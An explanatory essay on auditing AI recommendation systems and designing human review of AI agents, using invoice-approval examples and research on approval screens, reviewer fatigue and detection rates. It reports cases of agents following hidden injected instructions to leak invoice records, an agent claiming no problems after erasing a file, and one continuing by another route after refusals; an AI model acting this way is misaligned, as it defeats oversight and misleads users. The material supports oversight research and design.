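Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. This figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Suppose a checker model gives the wrong verdict on 8% of the 1,000 invoices. If its errors were unrelated to the assistant's, it would miss about 4 of the 50 bad invoices. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would miss about 37. Its overall accuracy would be 92% in both cases, so the company could not tell from the supplier's accuracy figure which situation it was in. The correlation for invoices may differ from the one Hossain and colleagues measured, and the company can measure it only on cases that have been checked.

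Checking a model's confidence with a different kind of model doesn't necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. Some of these may not have been errors, because the reference answers came from human raters who sometimes disagreed with each other.

Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging about using a second model as a checker. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. Adding internal signals from a second model also made repeated errors easier to detect. These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions that both models got wrong and that had just three wrong options. Many of Tan's questions had countless possible wrong answers,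 and the older models Tan tested may have differed more in their weaknesses.

A second model can help find suspicious cases, but it shouldn't be used to establish the truth in the third step of the audit. Kim and colleagues show that when one model grades another's answers, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers they share. A simple program that searches past payments for the same delivery note may be a better checker than another language model. It can also fail, for example if a clerk mistyped the note's number, but it is unlikely to fail on the same invoices as the assistant.

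### Outcomes known for only some cases

In many kinds of work, people learn the outcome only if they decide one way. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem that arises when doctors give the definitive test only to patients they select. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), this can bias estimates of a test's accuracy.

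Suppose reviewers reject 60 of the 1,000 invoices and nobody follows them up. The company later discovers that 20 of the 940 it paid were bad. The assistant's error rate on the paid invoices is 2.1%, but if 30 of the 60 rejected invoices were also bad, its error rate on all 1,000 is 5%. Without checking the rejected invoices, the company knows only that between 20 and 80 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong.

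Statistical corrections can narrow this range under assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded details, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The first assumption fails if a reviewer rejects an invoice because of a phone call that nobody logged. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose using experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree.

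There is a simpler solution for invoices. The second step of the audit includes rejected invoices, and the company doesn't have to pay them for a checker to find out whether the goods arrived. A bank can't find out whether an applicant would repay without making the loan, so it would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. It can do that with small loans, but a court can't release dangerous defendants to see whether they reoffend.

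### Rare frauds, slow changes and disputed answers

Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If two of the 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, a sample of 300 will miss both about half the time. When severe errors mostly involve large sums, the company can check every large invoice and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results:

overall error rate = sum over groups of (share of all cases × error rate in the group)

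Suppose checkers find 10 bad invoices among all 50 large ones, and 10 more in a sample of 250 from the other 950. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4%, or 4.8%. Dividing 20 errors by 300 checks would give 6.7%, because large invoices are overrepresented among the 300 checked.

The company can also run copies of known frauds through the assistant to see how many it would pay. If it catches all 30, the highest plausible miss rate is about 10%, by the rule of three. The test doesn't measure how often fraud occurs, and a new kind of fraud might get past the assistant.

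Gradual changes are hard to detect with small audits. In the earlier example, duplicates under new invoice numbers raised the error rate in the 99% group from 3% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, the company would need to check roughly 260 new invoices from that group, which takes three months at 20 a week. The company can notice a change in the kinds of invoices arriving much sooner, because that requires no checking, and the change can prompt an extra audit.

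A measured rate, like a calibration score, applies only to the task it came from. Shen took the confidence thresholds that had kept errors below 20% on science questions and applied them to the questions about misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Some questions have no settled answer to check against. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) predicts neurological recovery, which is never observed in some patients because of treatment decisions. It scores the model against known outcomes where they exist and against expert judgments for the other patients, and keeps the two results separate. A grant competition could similarly ask several experts to judge each sampled application without seeing the AI's view. If the experts agree with each other 80% of the time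 and the AI agrees with them equally often, telling a reviewer that 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong would be misleading. The reviewer's screen could instead show both agreement rates.

### What an audit costs

The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many cases are checked, not on how many the company handles, so even a company that bought an assistant to save work may be able to afford to check it this carefully. Suppose a company receives 52,000 invoices a year, and a full check takes 15 minutes and costs £8.

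| | Audit of 1,000 random invoices | Full check of all 52,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 250 hours | 13,000 hours |
| Cost | £8,000 | £416,000 |
| Bad invoices found, if 5% are bad | about 50 | about 2,600 |

The audit costs about 2% as much as checking the whole group, but finds only about 2% of the bad invoices. Its main value is in showing where further checking is worthwhile. Suppose a bad payment costs £500 on average. If the assistant's 99% rating were accurate, checking an invoice would save £5 on average, which is less than the check costs. At the measured error rate of 3%, a check saves £15, and at the bottom of the 95% interval it saves £10. Both are more than the check costs, so the company would have been wrong to leave these invoices unchecked. If the audit had found an error rate of 0.5%, checking the whole group would have wasted money.

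The audit is still necessary even if people review everything, because reviewers who see the assistant's recommendation first will miss some of its errors, and their approvals can't show how many. Each new model or prompt also requires another audit, but three in a year would still take only about 6% of the work of a full check.

The objection is much stronger for small organisations. A firm with 20 invoices a week would need 15 weeks to collect the 300 cases that the rule of three requires, and the assistant might change in the meantime. The firm would do better to check every invoice and log the results. Audits are also difficult where finding the correct answer requires a biopsy or takes years, so a reviewer may have to use a rate measured from few cases, shown with its uncertainty interval.

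## Showing the evidence before the recommendation

A recommendation can change which facts a reviewer looks for. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, explains this with a theory that Klein and colleagues built from studies of experts at work. In the theory, a person starts with a tentative idea of what is going on, called a frame, which guides the search for facts and may change as facts come in. Experts who decide well also look for facts that count against their frame. A recommendation gives the reviewer a frame before they have seen any facts, and Miller argues that people tend to fixate on it, looking for support for that one answer without considering others.

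Suppose an assistant recommends paying an £18,400 invoice from a supplier whose bank account changed six days ago. A reviewer who first reads that they should pay because the supplier is known and the amount matches the order will probably open the order and check the amount. If they notice the new account, they may assume the change is routine, as most are. A reviewer who sees the new account first has to make sense of it without a recommendation, so they are more likely to phone the supplier.

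Evidence-first presentation means showing the checkable facts of a case before the system's recommendation and reasons. Milder designs show the recommendation alongside better evidence. Stricter ones withhold the recommendation entirely, or until the reviewer has recorded a judgment.

### Sources beside the answer

The mildest design adds a link or a passage that supports the AI's claims. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time.

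| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without links, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Only the two versions with links reversed this. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with links alone, and adding an explanation undid most of that improvement.

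Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source, and overall people opened at least one for about 26% of the answers that had links. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. That difference may partly reflect that the people who opened sources were more careful to begin with.

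Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. This did little harm here because the links were real and mostly led to accurate information, but an invented or irrelevant link could also make a wrong answer seem more credible.

In Kim and colleagues' study, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers suggest that software could highlight contradictions. However, the comparison includes only three questions with contradictory explanations, and Wen and colleagues found that training for human approval can make contradictions rarer.

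People look at evidence much more often when it is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Beside each verdict were two boxes that participants could click to open documents about the claim. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

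Participants chose to use 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They separated right from wrong much better than participants in the experiment with links, but the documents may not be the reason, because everyone had them and there was no group without them to compare with. The alternative to using a verdict was "do more research", which had no downside for them.

A written explanation reduced how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. This fairly directly supports the idea that text from the AI narrows the search for facts. The explanations had no detectable effect on how many wrong verdicts people used, perhaps because most participants still read at least one document.

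Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was. Some trusted passages more because they contained statistics. A screen that shows a fact should therefore also show its source.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

A stricter design presents both sides. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, two-sided arguments modestly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but readers still saw which answer the AI had chosen. Miller proposes a design called evaluative AI, which leaves out the recommendation. The person suggests a possible answer, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The person can repeat this with other answers before choosing one.

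Miller compares this to a friend who asks about your plan and points out its strengths and weaknesses, rather than one who tells you what to do. In a poll during a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred the first friend. Miller recommends the approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough for a person to explore the options. That rules out most of the 1,000 invoices in the running example, but a large payment to a new bank account would qualify.

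To put this into practice, a system needs a way to measure how strongly each fact supports each answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence:

weight of a fact for a hypothesis = log (P(fact | hypothesis) ÷ P(fact | any other hypothesis))

The weight of a fact is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the logarithm of the final odds, provided the facts are independent of one another given whether the hypothesis is true.

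Suppose the hypothesis is that an invoice is a duplicate, which is true of 30 of the 1,000 invoices. The invoice cites a delivery note that the company has already paid for, as do 90% of duplicates and 1% of other invoices. In base-10 logarithms, this fact has a weight of +1.95. But the invoice number is new, which is true of 20% of duplicates and 99% of other invoices, so that fact has a weight of −0.69. The weights add up to +1.26, which multiplies the odds by about 18 and raises the chance of a duplicate from 3% to 36%. A reviewer would see one strong fact for the hypothesis and a weaker one against it, both of which a bare recommendation to pay would hide.

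Le and colleagues tested this method with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. The model's prediction was wrong for half the houses. Two of the three groups never saw the prediction, so the table shows how often people's answers matched it.

| What people saw | Answer matched a wrong prediction | Answer differed from a right prediction | Average time |
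|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 min |
| Evidence on the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 min |
| Evidence on all three prices, no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 min |

When people saw evidence on all three prices, they repeated far fewer of the model's errors and took no longer, but they also departed from more of its correct predictions. Their Brier score, which here measured how well their confidence matched the correctness of their answers, improved from 0.29 to 0.27.

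Hiding the prediction was not enough by itself, because people who saw only the evidence often couldn't tell which price it was about. They relied on their own knowledge of houses instead, and so departed from many correct predictions.

The approach also depends on good evidence. For one expensive house, the model's evidence entirely favoured a medium price and was strongly against a high one. Every participant who saw it chose medium. Removing the recommendation made little difference for this house, because the evidence pointed to the same wrong answer. The same danger applies to *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), a tool that displays evidence for and against several diagnoses of a photographed skin mark.

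### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. In one design, participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in a third they waited 30 seconds for it.

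The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well people identified that ingredient.

| | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
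| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing people to think recovered nearly half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions, but it did not improve accuracy overall. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the table implies that people's accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, which almost cancelled the gain on the rest. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

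People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with an AI, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who prefer an adviser who makes them think, as Miller's audience did, may lose that preference when they have a long queue of decisions to make.

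On one measure, forcing helped people who said they enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who got both the ingredient and the substitute right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

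Other comparisons of answering before and after seeing the AI's answer also show no consistent gain in accuracy from answering first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better decisions when they answered first. Le and colleagues describe another in which the order made no significant difference to accuracy, although people who answered first were 65% more likely to revise their answers. The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues also found no detectable effect of order on final accuracy.

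Judging first seems to replace some overreliance with underreliance. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice used it less, even though the AI was more accurate. Underreliance was also the main failure in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, where people had mostly answered before seeing the AI's advice. This trade-off suits a company that loses much more from a bad payment than from a late one.

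Forensic science has a stricter procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features, without seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then compares the two, and may revise the first analysis but has to record what changed and why. An examiner who saw the suspect's print first could read its features into a smudged mark.

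In an approval, the invoice and the company's records would correspond to the mark, and the AI's recommendation to the suspect's print. Compared with answering first, the main addition is the written record. If a reviewer first described a change of bank account as unconfirmed and later approved the payment, the record would show whether the reviewer had made a phone call in between or had only read the AI's explanation. None of the experiments above tested such a record.

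### What an approval prompt should contain

When an AI agent asks for permission to act, the prompt often contains no evidence to show first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of AI agents that misused their access to files or were vulnerable to such misuse. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid frequent prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

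One user asked an agent to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Short commands can be just as unclear. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. People chose to publish these reports, so the counts don't show how often such prompts cause harm.

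Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and asking for approval afterwards. Their prototype file system holds back all changes until the user accepts them. It lists the files the agent has changed, deleted or renamed, so the user doesn't have to predict the effect of a command or trust the agent's account of it. In one report, an agent claimed there were no problems right after it had erased a file. The method can't reverse a leak, such as an agent reading a password, so the system asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

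Even the exact effect of an action can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what happened earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example with invoices in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice records into a report. When the agent asks to send the report, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing what the file contains.

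In their experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
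| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

With the short description, people were 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as a harmful one. With the last screen, they were 3.6 times as likely, so their approval was better evidence that a request was legitimate. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of organising them was uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

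The last screen quoted the user's original instruction and stated in one sentence what the pending action would do. In the example, this sentence said that the attachment came from individual invoice records and would go to the auditor. It did not label the request as forbidden, so the reviewer still had to compare the request with the instruction. Each statement linked to the recorded events behind it.

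Those records came from software that logged the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of them. The design also shows missing records as missing instead of treating them as a sign of safety. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could create the automation bias that the screen was meant to reduce, but they did not test such a summary.

### Two screens for the same invoice

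A conventional approval screen for the bracket supplier's invoice might look like this:

> **Pay £18,400 to Harlow Brackets**
>
> The amount matches purchase order 7731, the goods have arrived, and the supplier's bank details are up to date.
>
> Confidence: 99%
>
> Approve / Reject

Every statement in the summary is true. The bank details are up to date because somebody changed them six days ago. But a reviewer can learn about the change only by leaving the screen and opening the supplier's file, and nothing in the summary suggests a reason to do so.

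The evidence-first version starts with the company's records and has no recommendation or Approve button.

| | What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due | £18,400, beside an image of the invoice | Scanned invoice |
| Ordered | 400 brackets at £46, order 7731 | Purchasing system |
| Received | 400 brackets | Warehouse records |
| Earlier payments for this delivery | None | Payment records |
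| Account to pay | New account, changed six days ago after an email | Payment instruction and supplier file's change history |
| Phone confirmation of the new account | None on record | Call log |

The reviewer then enters "pay", "hold" or "can't tell", along with the number of brackets received and how the company confirmed the new account. The last entry is hard to fill in here because the company never confirmed the account, which is a good reason to choose "hold" and phone the supplier on the number the company already had.

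After the reviewer enters a decision, the screen shows the assistant's recommendation and reasons, with a link from each claim to the record behind it. It also shows the assistant's measured accuracy on similar invoices instead of its stated confidence. The reviewer can then change the decision but must give a reason, and the software keeps both decisions.

All the facts in the table should come from the systems that hold them, through fixed searches that the assistant can't alter. The payment instruction matters most, since it determines where the money will go. If the amount or the account changes after approval, the approval should no longer count. The assistant can still read the scan, point out discrepancies and suggest further checks, but the screen should label this output as the assistant's. The scanned image should appear next to the amount because the assistant may have misread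 the figure.

Company records can also be wrong. If a fraudster has persuaded a clerk to change the supplier's account, the payment will match the supplier file because both contain the fraudster's account. The table therefore includes the change history and the phone confirmation as well as the current account.

### Objections to the second screen

An evidence-first screen takes longer to use. The house-price experiment found no extra time, but its participants had to study each case whichever version they saw. Reviewers of agent requests took about twice as long with the fullest screens as with the short description. If the evidence-first screen added 45 seconds per invoice, 1,000 invoices would take another 12.5 hours, which would cost £400 at the £32 an hour implied by the earlier audit costs.

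Suppose showing reviewers evidence on every option, instead of a prediction, changed their behaviour as much as it changed people's in the house-price experiment. They would stop about 10 more of the 50 bad invoices but also hold back about 63 more of the 950 good ones. At £500 per bad payment, the company would save about £5,100. After paying for the reviewers' time, it would gain overall if each wrongly delayed invoice cost less than about £75.

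This estimate is rough because the model in that experiment was wrong half the time and participants never saw its prediction, whereas the second screen reveals the recommendation. But it shows that most of the cost may come from holding back good invoices, not from the extra seconds.

A stronger objection is that the AI may be more accurate than the reviewer. A reviewer who sticks to the first judgment will then usually be wrong when the two disagree. For an invoice, the best way to settle the disagreement is to check another fact, for example by phoning the supplier. When no such fact exists, as in some judgments about grant applications, holding back the recommendation may only lower accuracy.

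The model that makes the recommendation could also select the evidence, and the reviewer might then see a one-sided case presented as neutral evidence. Showing a fixed set of records for every invoice prevents most of this, but the set can't cover unusual problems nobody anticipated, so the reviewer still needs a way to search the records directly. Assessing a long report or a legal argument requires selecting the relevant passages, and using a model may be the only affordable way to do that. A second search for evidence against the recommendation would help, but it could miss the same things as the first.

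Finally, reviewers may treat the first judgment as a formality. Someone who expects the assistant to be right can enter "pay" on every invoice, wait for the recommendation and then follow it. Asking for details from the records makes this harder, because the reviewer has to look up the quantity received or notice that nobody confirmed the account. Reviewers can still copy the quantity without thinking, though. These experiments were too short to show how many reviewers would still make a real first judgment after a year of routine invoices.

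## Deciding which cases reach a reviewer, and checking the reviewer

Even the best approval screen only works if the reviewer reads it. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Coding agents make it likely because they may ask for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day. A company therefore has to decide which cases a person should review, and find out how many errors reviewers catch.

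### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and answered an agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved, replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

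With so many testers, the average is fairly precise (95% interval roughly 12% to 16%), but it may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it to justify replacing permission prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a deleted file. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. People who click quickly see more prompts, so they were more likely to reach 50, which may partly explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

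Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative. People evidently do read some requests, although many of these rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error they found. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

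Detection can be much higher. Volunteers using the best screen in the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues refused 76% of harmful agent requests. But they saw only a few requests, and half were harmful, so they had good reason to be suspicious.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules that people set in advance help, in a study with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action,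 such as spending money.

The group with its own rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the model. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out in this group.

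Fatigue doesn't explain this result well, because people with rules saw fewer prompts (10.9) than people who decided on every action (18). Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't show this, partly because participants' own choices determined which requests they saw. Yan, rather than the participants, also decided which requests counted as overreach, and nearly everyone approved one of them, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the approval rates are still 61% for people with rules and 32% for people who decided on every action.

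Before the task, participants in the group with rules said that an assistant should never take certain actions, but they later approved 24 of the 56 requests to take those actions. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about their work with agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, and 42% sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

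These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. But 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They already choose which requests to examine based on how risky each one looks, and a company can make that choice with better information.

### Which cases repay a review

The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile also tells a company which cases to send to a reviewer. Here the chance that the check exposes an error is the reviewer's detection rate, the share of errors they catch, so review pays when

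error probability × loss × detection rate > cost of review

Dividing both sides by the loss and the detection rate gives the lowest error probability at which a review is worthwhile:

threshold = cost of review ÷ (loss × detection rate)

Suppose an American company uses the same invoice assistant for larger bills. A bad payment costs it $5,000, a review costs $20, and its reviewers catch 30% of bad invoices. A review is worth its cost when the chance that the invoice is bad exceeds 20 ÷ (5,000 × 0.3), or 1.33%.

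For invoices that the assistant rates at 99%, the stated error rate is 1%. At that rate, a review would save $15 on average, less than its $20 cost, so the company would skip it. But the earlier audit measured an error rate of 3%, at which a review saves $45 on average. Reviewing all 700 invoices in that group would cost $14,000 and prevent $31,500 in losses, so trusting the stated figure would cost the company $17,500. Even 2%, the bottom of the audit's 95% interval, is above the threshold for review.

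The detection rate matters as much as the error rate. The table uses the same $5,000 loss and $20 review cost, with the two rates from Anthropic's experiment as examples of poor detection.

| Detection rate | Error rate at which review starts to pay | Average gain from reviewing an invoice with a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | $100.00 |
| 30% | 1.33% | $25.00 |
| 13.6% | 2.9% | $0.40 |
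| 5% | 8% | −$12.50 |

The rule sends fewer cases to review as reviewers get worse, but this doesn't make the skipped cases safe. An unreviewed invoice in the 3% group still costs the company $150 on average. The rule also compares only one kind of review with no review, and a better review may beat both. A $60 check that caught 80% of bad invoices would save $120, for a net gain of $60 instead of $25.

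Reviewers also delay good invoices by mistake. If they delay 2% of good invoices, at a cost of $100 each, the threshold rises from 1.33% to about 1.5%.

The detection rate should count only rejections that prevent the loss. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that a coding agent had stopped asking for permission after several refusals but kept working, apparently by another route. Refusing one command may achieve little if the agent can reach the same result with a different one.

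### Severe and irreversible actions

For the worst outcomes, the error probability in the rule is impossible to measure. Suppose an agent can delete a customer database, at a loss of $2 million. If a review costs $20 and catches 30% of errors, it pays when the chance of error is above one in 30,000. By the rule of three, a company would need about 90,000 checked deletions without an error to show that the true rate is below that. The average loss is also a poor guide when a single loss could close the company.

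Such cases need a rule based on the type of action, whatever the assistant's record or confidence. For example, a company could require review of every deletion of data that has no backup and every first payment to a new bank account. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Even when review is compulsory, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors misses the other 70%. Two reviewers working independently at that rate would together catch 51%, or fewer if they tended to miss the same errors. Making the action reversible, or removing the agent's ability to take it, may protect the company better. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56% of practitioners said they would never give an agent administrator access.

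Reversible actions may need less attention than they now get. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how. Yan suggests letting the agent take reversible actions without approval, after a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### How much a reviewer can take on

Sending more cases to a reviewer can make every review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum after 65 reviews.

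The test used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer received all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When a program sent the reviewer only the 64% that looked riskiest, 42% of the dangerous actions got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no human reviewer took part.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent makes 200 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches dangerous requests at the rates Anthropic observed, which were 17% among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. A reviewer who sees all 200 in random order catches 0.8 dangerous requests on average. If a filter selects 50 requests that include 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 1.4 while reviewing a quarter as many requests, though most of the dangerous ones still get through.

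When reviewers don't have time for every case above the threshold, the company should start with those where a minute of review saves the most money, which may not be those with the highest error rates. An invoice with a 15% chance of an error that would lose $300 has an expected loss of $45, while one with a 2% chance of an error that would lose $20,000 has an expected loss of $400. The company also needs to check some randomly chosen cases from below the threshold, or it won't find out if their error rate rises.

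### Testing the reviewer

The threshold depends on a detection rate that few companies know. Planting errors is the most direct way to measure it. The company puts an invoice it knows is bad in the queue, makes sure that approving it can't move any money, and records whether the reviewer stops it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests for people who oversee AI agents, and suggest that a missed error could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

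A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 6 out of 20, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. In the example with $5,000 losses, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.8%. Catching 30 out of 100 narrows the interval to between 22% and 40%. Ten reviewers who each received one planted error a week would produce 100 results in ten weeks.

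Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Reusing errors that earlier audits found, but changing the names and amounts, reduces this problem. Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because reviewers who often find errors have more reason to look for them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Reviewers paid a bonus for each planted error they catch would have an incentive to learn what planted errors look like.

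A blind second review can reveal errors that nobody planted. Another reviewer judges a random sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the first reviewer stopped 12 bad invoices in the sample, the second stopped 15, and 6 were the same. The first reviewer caught 6 of the 15 that the second one found, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. In general,

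first reviewer's detection rate ≈ bad cases both found ÷ bad cases the second found

If the 12 bad invoices the first reviewer caught were 40% of the total, the sample contained about 30, of which 9 were missed by both reviewers. This assumes that the second reviewer was equally likely to catch a bad invoice whether or not the first had caught it. In practice, both will probably miss the best-hidden errors, so the first reviewer's true detection rate is likely to be below 40%.

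Rejection rates for each type of case take almost no effort to collect. In the audit example, the error rate among invoices rated 99% was 15% for suppliers with new billing software and 1% for the rest. A reviewer who rejects 2% of each kind is probably not looking at what makes them different. But a reviewer could reject 15% of the first kind at random, so rejection rates that match the error rates don't prove that the reviewer is catching the right invoices.

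Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching review times. It is a warning sign when a reviewer spends less and less time per case while approving the same share, or takes no longer over complicated cases than simple ones. These signs are easy to misread, because experience also makes people faster. The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that spending time on a case doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors.

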